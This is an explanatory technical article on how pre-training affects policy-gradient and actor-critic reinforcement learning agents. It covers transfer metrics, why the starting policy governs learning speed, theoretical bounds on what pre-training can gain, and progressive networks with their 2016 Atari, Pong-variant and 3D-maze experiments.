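# Positive transfer from pre-training in policy-gradient and actor-critic reinforcement learning

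## Policy-gradient agents, pre-training and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions, rather than being shown the correct ones, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward.

Most reinforcement learning agents start each task with random network weights and carry nothing over from earlier tasks. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the field's standard paradigm. They contrast it with computer vision and language processing, where practitioners first train a large network on broad data and then adapt it to a particular task. Applying the same approach to reinforcement learning has had uneven results. After pre-training, some agents learn a new task several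 times faster than they would from random weights, some gain nothing, and some learn more slowly.

### States, rewards and policies

At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, and gets back a reward $r_t$ and the next state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013), the agent saw the last four screen frames, chose among 4 to 18 joystick actions depending on the game, and was rewarded according to the change in score. Much of the difficulty of learning comes from delay, since a reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

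The agent therefore cares about the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the network that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. All the algorithms described below are model-free, meaning they learn from samples of play without building a model of how the environment responds to each action.

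### The policy gradient and the critic

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's weights directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of that direction as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the weights of the policy network, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes that action more probable in the same state. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual result from that state. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way, in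 proportion to its size. $\hat{g}$ is the average of these contributions over a batch of *N* recent time steps. The algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction of $\hat{g}$, collects new experience, and repeats.

REINFORCE, a family of algorithms from 1992, used the raw return where this formula has the advantage. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose every episode of a game returns between 990 and 1,010 points. The raw return then pushes strongly toward every action the agent tries, good or bad, and the small differences that matter show up only after a great many samples. If the algorithm first subtracts 1,000, it pushes toward actions that did better than usual and away from the others. Subtracting a baseline like this lowers the variance of the estimate without biasing it, provided the baseline depends only on the state (Mnih, Puigdomènech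 Badia and colleagues, 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

The critic supplies the baseline. It is a learned estimate $V(s)$ of the return the agent can expect from state *s*, and an agent that trains one alongside its policy (the actor) is an actor-critic agent. After playing *k* further steps, the algorithm estimates the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

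The advantage is the sum of the rewards the agent collected, plus the critic's value for the state it reached, minus the critic's value for the state it left. If the critic predicted 10, and the agent then collected 3 and reached a state the critic values at 9, the advantage is +2 (ignoring the discount). The critic learns by ordinary regression, moving its prediction from 10 towards 12.

The actor and critic often share most of one network. In the 2016 agent of Mnih and colleagues, they shared every layer except the outputs. Reusing such a network transfers features shaped by training both the actor and the critic.

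### The algorithms

Four actor-critic algorithms recur in the work on transfer.

- **A3C** (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), from the same 2016 paper, runs many copies of the agent in parallel threads, each in its own copy of the environment, and every thread applies its updates to one shared set of weights. The threads are in different situations at any moment, and that variety keeps learning stable.
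- **IMPALA**, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, built to train one agent on dozens of tasks at once, separates playing from learning: many actors send their experience to a central learner. The learner's policy has usually moved on by the time the data arrive, so a correction called V-trace reweights each step by how likely the newer policy would have been to take the same action, with a cap on the weight.
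- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), the subject of the 2017 paper by Schulman and colleagues, takes several update steps on each batch and removes any incentive to move an action's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times. Without that limit the repeated updates wrecked the policy: on seven simulated robot tasks, the average score fell from 0.82 to −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.
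- **SAC** (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, keeps past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Its objective adds a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of actions, so the agent tries to succeed while behaving as unpredictably as it can.

A3C and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from experience that the current policy has just produced and then discard it. SAC is off-policy. It learns from a buffer that holds the actions of many older policies, so it usually needs less new experience. PPO is the most widely used on-policy algorithm, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026).

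Value-based methods choose actions using learned values, without a separate actor. DQN (the deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns the value of each action, meaning the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest value, apart from a small share of random moves for exploration. Training moves each value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, using steps drawn at random from a memory of past play. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent. After 7 million frames of play, Rainbow's median score across 57 Atari games matched DQN's best.

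The distinction between value and policy networks matters for transfer because a value network predicts future reward, which depends on everything about the task. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) note in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that a change to the rewards or dynamics in one part of a game can alter the correct values everywhere else. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every value but leaves the best action in each state unchanged, so a policy network would need no change.

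### Source tasks, target tasks and transfer

Agents are pre-trained on one or more source tasks, or on recorded data, and researchers measure the benefit on a new task, called the target task. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the pre-trained weights on the target task, often after replacing the output layer, since the tasks may require different actions. The baseline for every claim of transfer is training from scratch, which uses only the target task and starts from randomly initialised weights.

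The source and target tasks can differ in any part of the problem. In *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The target task might allow a different range of positions or joint torques, penalise acceleration where the source rewarded only distance, have different physics, or start the body in different poses. The knowledge that transfers can also vary. Xie and colleagues divide it into good representations, which help the agent interpret its observations, and reusable skills, which it can combine into more complex behaviour.

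Transfer is positive when the pre-trained agent learns the target task better than an agent trained from scratch, and negative when it learns the task worse. Zero-shot performance is the pre-trained agent's score on the target task before any training on it. A high zero-shot score does not guarantee positive transfer, since the agent may start well and then improve slowly.

### Measuring transfer

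Researchers define "better" in several ways. Most of these definitions go back to Taylor and Stone's *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009), which sets out the usual measures and the weakness of each.

The head start, or jumpstart, is the gap between the two agents' scores at the beginning of the target task. It doesn't measure learning on that task, because neither agent has trained on it yet. Steps to a threshold is the amount of training each agent needs to reach a chosen score, so the result depends on a choice that may be arbitrary. The final score compares the agents at the end of training, but it can be hard to tell whether either has stopped improving, and two agents may reach the same score after very different amounts of training. The area under the learning curve adds up the scores over the whole of training, so both a good start and fast progress increase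 it.

Much of the work on deep networks reports transfer as a ratio of areas under learning curves, expressed as a percentage. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) defines the transfer score as the area under the learning curve on the target task divided by the area for a network trained only on that task. A score of 100% means no difference from training from scratch. Taylor and Stone had earlier proposed the transfer ratio, which subtracts the baseline area before dividing by it, so that no difference gives a score of 0.

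To see how far the measures can conflict, suppose researchers test two agents on a target task five times at equal intervals, with the first test before any training on that task.

| Invented scores | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 160 |
| Pre-trained | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 280 |

The pre-trained agent has a head start of 30 points, which is also its zero-shot performance, and it reaches a threshold of 60 one test earlier than the other agent. With the total measured as the area under the curve, its transfer score is 280 / 160 = 175%, or a transfer ratio of 0.75. Transfer is positive by all of these measures. However, the pre-trained agent's final score is lower, at 70 against 80, and it never reaches a threshold of 80. The same run could therefore be reported as showing that pre-training nearly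 doubled performance or that it did harm, depending on the measure.

The percentage also depends on choices unrelated to the agents. If the researchers had stopped after the third test, the transfer score would have been 140 / 20 = 700%. If they had kept going and both agents had stayed at their final scores, the totals would have been equal at the seventeenth test, and stopping any later would have given a score below 100%. Shifting the zero point of the scoring also changes the result. With 100 points added to both agents' scores at every test, the same learning gives 780 / 660, or 118%. Taylor and Stone made the same objection to their own ratio. They recommended it mainly where both agents end at the same level or the task has a fixed duration, and advised reporting several measures together.

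Such reversals happen with real agents too. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other actor-critic algorithms, ACER and A2C, on 49 Atari games, training each algorithm from scratch. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training on 30 games, and ACER on 18. Over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER had the highest average reward on 28 games and PPO on 19.

All these measures start from the first step on the target task, so in their usual form they leave out the resources used in pre-training.

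### Actor-Mimic

Deep-learning work on transfer started with a value-based agent. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) took DQN agents that were each expert at one Atari game and trained a single network to imitate 13 of them. The experts' value estimates were hard to copy directly because their size varied widely between games, so the researchers converted them into action probabilities for the network to match. A second version of the network also learned to predict the experts' internal features. The researchers then used all the weights except the output layer to initialise a new DQN on each of seven unfamiliar games, and compared it with a DQN that started from random weights. Pre-training sped up learning on only some of the games. After 3 million frames of Breakout, the pre-trained agent scored 216 and the agent trained from scratch scored 29. On Star Gunner, the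 second version reached 36,070 after 5 million frames, against 1,508 from scratch, and Video Pinball also showed a large gain. Pre-training helped a little at the start on Krull and Road Runner and had no significant benefit on Gopher. On Robotank, the pre-trained agents were still behind after 10 million frames, with about 23 points to 34. The researchers suggested that similarity to the source games explained these differences, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The source games included Pong, whose paddle and ball resemble those of Breakout and Video Pinball, while Robotank was the only first-person 3D game in the set. The smaller differences are weak evidence because the scores were erratic (the Gopher agent trained from scratch fell from 1,820 to 633 within 2 million frames). Although the weights came from a network trained as a policy, the agent that learned the new games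 was a DQN, so the experiment did not show how pre-training would affect an actor-critic agent. Rusu and colleagues studied that question in 2016 using A3C, which they chose because it trained faster than DQN, and progressive networks, which add a new sub-network for every task.

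## Why the starting policy matters to a policy-gradient learner

An actor-critic agent such as A3C produces its own training data, so a poor initial policy hurts its learning more than poor initial weights hurt an image classifier's. The classifier still receives the right label for every image, however poor its initial weights. A policy-gradient agent learns only from the actions its current policy tries. If the policy almost never tries the action that earns a reward, the agent rarely receives the reward, so it rarely makes the update that would make the action more common.

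### Two actions, one reward

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. The policy has a single weight, the logit *z*, which sets the probability *p* of the rewarded action through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is *p* itself, so the policy gradient is the slope of *p* with respect to *z*:

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Estimating the gradient from samples gives the same result on average. The agent picks the rewarded action with probability *p*, and that action's log-probability has slope 1 − *p*. Otherwise the reward is 0, so the update is 0. The factor *p* therefore comes from how often the agent succeeds.

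If training moves *z* at a rate equal to the gradient, *p* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\cdot\frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

Integrating the inverse of this rate gives

$$F(p) = -\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the time from one probability to another is the difference between the two values of *F*. Time here means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1 a time of 13 is about 130 updates.

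| Starting *p* | Time to reach *p* = 0.9 | Compared with starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 1× |
| 0.05 | 38 | 2.9× |
| 0.01 | 121 | 9× |
| 0.001 | 1,026 | 77× |

For small *p*, the −1/*p* term dominates, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*p*. Of the 1,026 units in the last row, about 905 are spent raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1%. A pre-trained agent that succeeds 5% of the time therefore learns 27 times as fast as one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, even though its zero-shot performance makes it look useless. Raising the starting success rate from 5% to 50% speeds up learning only about threefold more.

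A transferred policy can also start worse than a random one. In this example, a random policy gives the rewarded action a probability of 0.5. If the source task rewarded the other action, the pre-trained policy may start at 0.001 and need 77 times as long as training from scratch. Longer pre-training makes this worse. Because the equation is symmetric, a policy that took 1,013 units of time to move from 0.5 to 0.999 on the source task needs another 1,013 on the target task to get back to 0.5, where a random policy starts. A policy that copies recorded actions can have the same problem if the recordings leave out a useful action.

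The calculation uses the exact average gradient, whereas real agents sample. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, analysed the sampled version on tasks with several actions and a single state. They proved that the agent eventually settles on the best action, so in these tasks a bad start slows learning but does not change the final policy. They also proved that in some cases the agent makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best action. In their simulations with ten actions and noisy rewards, agents that began with 3% or 2% on the best action went through long plateaus before finding it. Subtracting the average past reward as a baseline made these plateaus worse. The agent had mostly been choosing a mediocre action, so its average was close to that action's reward, and a rare try of the best action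 produced only a small update.

In a problem with three actions, two starting policies with nearly the same expected reward can learn at very different speeds. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, set the rewards at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and compared a policy that gave the actions probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% with one that gave them 1%, 5% and 94%. Their expected rewards are 0.153 and 0.149, so a zero-shot test would hardly separate them. The first policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. The second took more than 7,000 because it first moved towards the action worth 0.9. From there, the best action has an advantage of only about 0.1, and the policy seldom chooses it.

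### Entropy bonuses and the initial spread of actions

The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective. In the two-action task it changes the gradient to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − τ*z*), where *z* is the logit. At *p* = 0.001, *z* is −6.9, so a bonus of τ = 0.1 makes the first updates 1.7 times as large and cuts the time to reach *p* = 0.9 from 1,026 to about 657. The gain is modest because the gradient still contains the factor *p*. At τ = 1 the first updates are 7.9 times as large, but the bonus keeps rewarding randomness and the policy settles at *p* = 0.73.

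Mei and colleagues (2020) prove that an entropy bonus speeds up convergence in general, though towards a biased solution, and propose using it for a while and then switching it off. The bonus is also a crude way to explore, since it takes no account of what the agent has yet to learn. If a pre-trained policy is confident and right, the bonus pushes it back towards random behaviour, even before the agent has earned any reward on the target task.

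*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses a stronger penalty, the log barrier, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. In the two-action task it adds λ(½ − *p*) to the gradient, where λ is the penalty's strength. This term does not shrink as *p* approaches zero. At *p* = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 it is about 0.005, five times the gradient from the reward. An entropy bonus of the same strength adds about 0.00007.

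In theory, the natural policy gradient removes most of the delay by rescaling each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes this method as underlying PPO. For the two-action policy, it makes *z* rise at a constant rate, and a start at 0.001 takes only about 4 times as long as a start at 0.5. But this assumes that the agent knows the advantage of an action it almost never takes. At *p* = 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 tries contain no success, and rescaling cannot extract a direction from them.

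Robots usually have continuous actions, such as joint positions, and the policy outputs a mean for each action and adds random variation with some standard deviation. The starting standard deviation has the same role as *p* above. Suppose the useful action lies at least 3 units above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1, the agent tries it 0.13% of the time. A standard deviation of 2 raises that to 6.7%, and 0.5 lowers it to about one in a billion. If the standard deviation is too large, the agent may do too badly, or fall over too early, to learn anything.

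Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and found PPO very sensitive to the policy's initial standard deviation. Training rarely converged when this value was large, and when it was small, training was unstable and some runs learned nothing. They then gave PPO an actor like SAC's, which sets the standard deviation separately in each state. All eight runs converged but needed two to three times as many samples as SAC, and no method reached the target speed within 48 hours of computing.

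This is limited evidence about fine-tuning because the experiment imitated a case where the pre-trained policy fails completely in its new setting and must in effect start again. The random actions were also taken only inside a learned model of the robot, so part of the damage from a large spread came from entering regions where that model was inaccurate. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a PPO policy that could already walk, using only its mean action to collect data. The policy did reasonably well at first, then degraded and finally collapsed.

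### States the policy never reaches

Most tasks require a sequence of actions, and the starting policy also decides which states the agent reaches. For a policy with a separate logit for every action in every state, Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient as

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

where *V* is the expected return and *d*(*s*) is the share of time the policy spends in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. The two-action gradient is a special case with one state, where π is *p* and the advantage *A* is 1 − *p*. With many states, the agent learns nothing about a state it never visits, however large the advantage there.

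Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why the starting policy matters with a row of 50 states and a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that chooses at random needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> steps on average to reach the goal, and until it does, its estimate of the gradient is zero. If the agent starts out moving right two times in three, the average falls to 144 steps. Pre-training can therefore make such a task learnable without solving it. The same difficulty occurs outside toy problems. One real robot arm earned no reward when it learned from scratch.

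Their second example has two states, *i* and *j*. The agent initially spends 80% of its time in *i* and 20% in *j*. As it learns to stay in *i*, it visits *j* less often and so learns less about *j*, where it could do better. The share of time in *j* falls as low as 10<sup>−7</sup>, and the average reward plateaus for millions of time units. A policy can thus stall because it improved first in the states it initially visited most.

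Theorists measure the problem with the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the share of training episodes that start there. If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a room where 0.1% of episodes begin, the coefficient is at least 100. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a simple policy-gradient method reaches a near-optimal policy after a number of updates that grows at most with the square of this coefficient. They also give a tighter version of the underlying inequality, which replaces the starting states with the states that the current policy visits. This version matters for transfer because pre-training can change where the policy goes even when every episode starts in the same place.

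Kakade and Langford's remedy is to start episodes from many different states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Even that may not be enough. Li and colleagues built a task with at most three actions per state and ran the ordinary policy gradient with exact gradients, a uniformly random initial policy and episodes starting uniformly across all states. The number of updates it needed still grew faster than exponentially with how far ahead the agent must look. The delay builds up along a chain of states, because the agent can learn to act well in each state only once it behaves well further along. The learning time for each state is at least roughly that of the state two places further along, raised to the power 1.5, so a delay of 1,000 updates becomes about 32,000 and then 5.6 million. By this reasoning, a pre-trained policy that already handles the end of such a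 chain would avoid the longest delays.

This result does not apply to the natural policy gradient either. With exact gradients, the number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states or the mismatch coefficient. However, Agarwal and colleagues analyse policies that cannot represent every possible behaviour, which is closer to the case of a neural network. For these policies, the coefficient multiplies the approximation error.

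### How much pre-training can provably help

Good coverage explains why a particular starting policy helps, but it doesn't set a limit on the gain. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, asked how much any form of pre-training could achieve. They assumed that the source tasks and the target task are independent draws from one distribution, with the same states and actions but different rewards and dynamics. They measured regret, the total shortfall from the best possible policy over *K* episodes on the target task. This is the area between the agent's learning curve and the best achievable score.

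Their first result is that, for some sets of tasks, even an agent that knows the distribution exactly can reduce its regret by at most a constant factor as *K* grows without limit. Their proof gives a factor of 16, and they suspect that the true limit could be close to 1, which would mean almost no gain. What the agent learned beforehand is fixed, but the precision it needs on the target task keeps rising, so eventually nearly all of its knowledge comes from that task.

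Pre-training can help much more when the number of episodes, *K*, is fixed. One algorithm learns a good policy for each of many sampled tasks and keeps a small set that covers nearly all of them. On the target task, it tries the most promising policy and moves to the next if the rewards fall short of the prediction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about $\sqrt{CK}$, where *C* is the smallest number of tasks that accounts for nearly all of the task distribution's probability. The usual bound without pre-training is about $\sqrt{SAHK}$, for *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and *C* = 100, the bound with pre-training is 100 times smaller.

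Ye and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better than $\sqrt{CK}$ on every distribution. If each task has a different best action and all tasks are equally likely, the agent still has to test the actions one by one, so pre-training doesn't help. The gain from pre-training depends on how narrow the range of likely tasks is.

Experimenters should be cautious about applying these numbers. Real target tasks are seldom random draws from the distribution that produced the source tasks. For example, a researcher might train on Pong and then choose Breakout. The algorithm also stores many policies and eliminates the bad ones, whereas fine-tuning starts from one network and overwrites it. The constant-factor limit covers any algorithm, but it applies to training that continues indefinitely, and a sixteenfold cut in regret would exceed most reported gains.

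Deep networks violate a more basic assumption of the convergence theory, that each state has its own weights. With a tabular policy, training in one state does not change the policy in others, so pre-training can help only in states that the source and target tasks share. A network uses the same weights in every state, so features learned in one game can help on screens the agent has never seen. But during fine-tuning, shared weights also mean that updates from the states the agent visits first can ruin good behaviour in states it has not yet reached, and it may then never reach them.

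## Progressive networks: a new column for each task

Fine-tuning can destroy old skills because it changes the weights that hold them. Progressive networks (Rusu et al., 2016) avoid this by giving each task its own sub-network, called a column, and keeping the weights of older columns fixed. A new column receives the features that the older columns compute and learns how much to use them.

### Adding a column

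Suppose an agent learns Pong and then Boxing. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on Pong until it stops improving. This is column 1.
2. Freeze column 1, so that later training cannot change its weights.
3. Add column 2, which has the same layers and randomly initialised weights.
4. Train column 2 on Boxing. Each layer above the first receives the output of the layer below it in column 2. Through learned links called lateral connections, it also receives the output of the matching layer in column 1.

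For a third game, the researchers freeze both columns and add another, with lateral connections from each of them. In symbols, layer *i* of column *k* receives an input *x* from its own column and an input *y* from the older ones, and computes its output from their sum:

$$x = W_i^{(k)} h_{i-1}^{(k)}, \qquad y = \sum_{j<k} U_i^{(k:j)} h_{i-1}^{(j)}, \qquad h_i^{(k)} = f(x + y)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is the layer's output, a list of numbers, and $h_0$ is the screen. The matrix $W_i^{(k)}$ holds the column's own weights and $U_i^{(k:j)}$ holds the lateral connections from column *j*. The function *f* replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

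For example, a unit in the Boxing column whose own inputs add up to −0.4 outputs 0 without lateral connections. A unit in the Pong column that responds to moving objects might have the value 2 on the same screen and feed the Boxing unit through a lateral weight of 0.5. This adds 1.0 to the Boxing unit's input, so it outputs 0.6. If motion is irrelevant in Boxing, training can push that weight towards zero.

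In practice, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral connections with small networks called adapters:

$$h_i^{(k)} = f\left(W_i^{(k)} h_{i-1}^{(k)} + U_i^{(k)} f\left(V_i^{(k)}\, \alpha_{i-1}^{(<k)}\, h_{i-1}^{(<k)}\right)\right)$$

The term $h_{i-1}^{(<k)}$ is a list of the features from all earlier columns. The adapter multiplies this list by a learned scalar α, compresses it with the matrix *V*, applies *f*, and passes the result to the new column through *U*. In convolutional layers, which process images, a 1×1 convolution compresses the features by mixing the feature maps at each pixel.

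A trained column may produce much larger numbers than a randomly initialised one, which could swamp the new column's own signals at the start of training. The scalar therefore starts at a small random value, and training adjusts it.

Forgetting is impossible by construction. The training algorithm treats the old weights as constants, and the lateral connections run only from old columns to new ones, so the Pong column never receives anything that the Boxing column computes. Given the same screen, the Pong column produces exactly the same action probabilities before and after the agent learns Boxing. For the same reason, learning Boxing cannot improve the agent's play at Pong.

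A new column also starts with a random output layer, so its first policy on the target task is close to random, however good the agent was at the source task. This prevents a start worse than random, as in the two-action example, but also a very good one. Any gain has to come from features that speed up learning. The same is true of fine-tuning when researchers replace the output layer, although a fine-tuned network keeps its old features in place, while a new column has to learn its connections to them.

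### The 2016 experiments

Rusu and colleagues trained every agent with A3C. Each column was a small actor-critic network with three convolutional layers of 12 filters, a layer of 256 units, and separate outputs for the policy and the value. They tested three groups of tasks.

- **Pong variants.** They altered the game's appearance by adding fixed noise, making the background black or white, zooming and shifting the picture, or flipping it vertically, horizontally or both ways. Something learned on one variant should clearly be useful on another.
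- **Atari games.** The source games were Pong, River Raid and Seaquest. Five of the 12 targets had also been targets for Actor-Mimic (Gopher, Krull, Road Runner, Robotank and Star Gunner). The other seven were Alien, Asterix, Boxing, Centipede, Hero, James Bond and Wizard of Wor.
- **3D mazes.** In an environment called Labyrinth, the agent saw the maze from a first-person view and earned points for collecting items such as apples. It lost points for others, such as lemons. The layouts and items varied between levels.

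The experiments compared progressive networks with four baselines, all trained with the same algorithm. The first was a single column trained from scratch on the target task. The second and third were columns trained on a source task and then adapted to the target, one by retraining only its output layer and the other by fine-tuning all its layers. The fourth was a two-column progressive network whose first column kept its random initial weights. This network had the same structure and size as the trained version but no knowledge to transfer.

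The table gives mean and median transfer scores in per cent. Each score averages the best 3 of 25 runs.

| Agent | Pong variants (mean / median) | Atari (mean / median) | 3D mazes (mean / median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Fine-tuning, output layer only | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Fine-tuning, whole network | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
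| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive network, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
| Progressive network, four columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

Retraining only the output layer failed badly, with a mean of 41% on Atari. This method works well for image classifiers pre-trained on large, varied sets of photographs, but an agent trained on one game probably learns only the features that game needs, and a new output layer cannot make up for missing ones. Even a flipped or recoloured version of Pong was too different from the original for the method to work. The loss was smaller in the mazes, which look more alike, but the agent still could not learn to recognise new reward items.

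On Atari, fine-tuning the whole network did as well on average as a two-column progressive network (133% against 132%). Progressive networks had a higher average only with three or four columns. Those networks had also trained on two or three source games, while the fine-tuned network had trained on one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of extra pre-training. The median rose only slightly, from 112% with two columns to 116% with four.

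Progressive networks have a clearer lead in the number of games that benefited. They had positive transfer on 8 of the 12 target games and negative transfer on 2, whereas full fine-tuning had positive transfer on 5. For example, fine-tuning a Seaquest agent on Gopher caused negative transfer, but a progressive network with a Seaquest column avoided it. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the new column was better able to ignore irrelevant features. However, 12 games is a small sample. If the two methods were equally likely to help on any game, progressive networks would still lead by at least this much about one time in five.

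In the mazes, the two-column network and fine-tuning had similar median transfer scores, 115% and 112%, although their means were 491% and 235%. A few very large scores must account for most of the difference in means. For instance, nine pairs of tasks at 115% and one at 3,875% would give the two-column network's mean and median. Such scores arise easily when training from scratch earns almost nothing, because the transfer score then has a denominator close to zero. On the easy levels, which were full of rewards, every agent learned quickly, so there was little to gain from transfer. Progressive networks had their advantage on the harder levels.

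### How much of the gain came from the architecture

Part of the progressive network's gain on the Pong variants and in the mazes came from its architecture. With a random first column, which contains no knowledge to transfer, the network still scored 134% on the Pong variants and 185% in the mazes, where 100% is the score from training from scratch. On Pong, that is 34 of the 109 percentage points that the two-column network gained with a trained first column.

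The gain from knowledge is therefore smaller than it appears from the headline scores. Dividing the progressive network's median score by the random-column network's puts the gain at roughly 29% on the Pong variants, 18% on Atari and 6% in the mazes. On Atari, the random column gave no benefit (its median was 96%), so the whole gain there seems to come from what the first column had learned.

Random features can help because they still carry information about the screen. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, describes Pong agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights while the layers above learned. All five agents finished with scores between +16 and +20, on a scale from −21 to +21, but they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained convolutional layers to reach an average score of zero.

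Much of that delay came from Pong's background, which is bright, never changes and fills most of the screen. It made the random features large and nearly constant, and many units in the next layer stopped responding to any input. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every frame, the agents reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained convolutional layers did on ordinary screens. Without the subtraction, none reached that score in 50 million steps. The same change did not close the gap in Breakout.

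These agents had to rely on random features, whereas the second column in the 2016 baseline could also train its own convolutional layers. Random features could therefore plausibly have given the second column useful extra inputs from the first step of training. Alternatively, the small columns may simply have benefited from more units. Rusu and colleagues did not include a single column with as many parameters as the two-column network, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

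### Which old features the new column uses

Because a progressive network keeps its old features intact, researchers can check which of them the new policy depends on. The most direct test is to add random noise to one layer of one column. If the score falls sharply, the policy relies on that layer. Rusu and colleagues found this test too slow to use widely, so they developed a faster approximation, Average Fisher Sensitivity (AFS), which gave similar results.

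AFS measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to small changes in a feature. For feature *m* in layer *i* of column *k*, the calculation starts with

$$\hat F_i^{(k)}(m,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \hat h_i^{(k)}(m)}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative is how much the log-probability of the chosen action changes per unit change in the feature. The hat on *h* means that the features have first been put on a common scale, since otherwise a feature with large values would look less important than it is. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trained agent's states and actions on the target task.

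The result is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to its inputs. It approximates the noise test because changing the feature by a small amount δ shifts the policy by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat F\delta^2$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

AFS then compares the columns by dividing each column's sensitivity by the total for all columns:

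$$\text{AFS}_k = \frac{F_k}{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_K}$$

Here $F_k$ is short for $\hat F_i^{(k)}(m,m)$, the sensitivity to feature *m* in layer *i* of column *k*, and *K* is the number of columns.

If the average squared derivative is 0.09 for a feature in the Pong column and 0.01 for the same-numbered feature in the new column, their AFS scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Individual scores should be interpreted with care because features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 5 in one column has no special relation to feature 5 in another. Summing the scores over a whole layer better shows how much the policy relies on each column at that depth.

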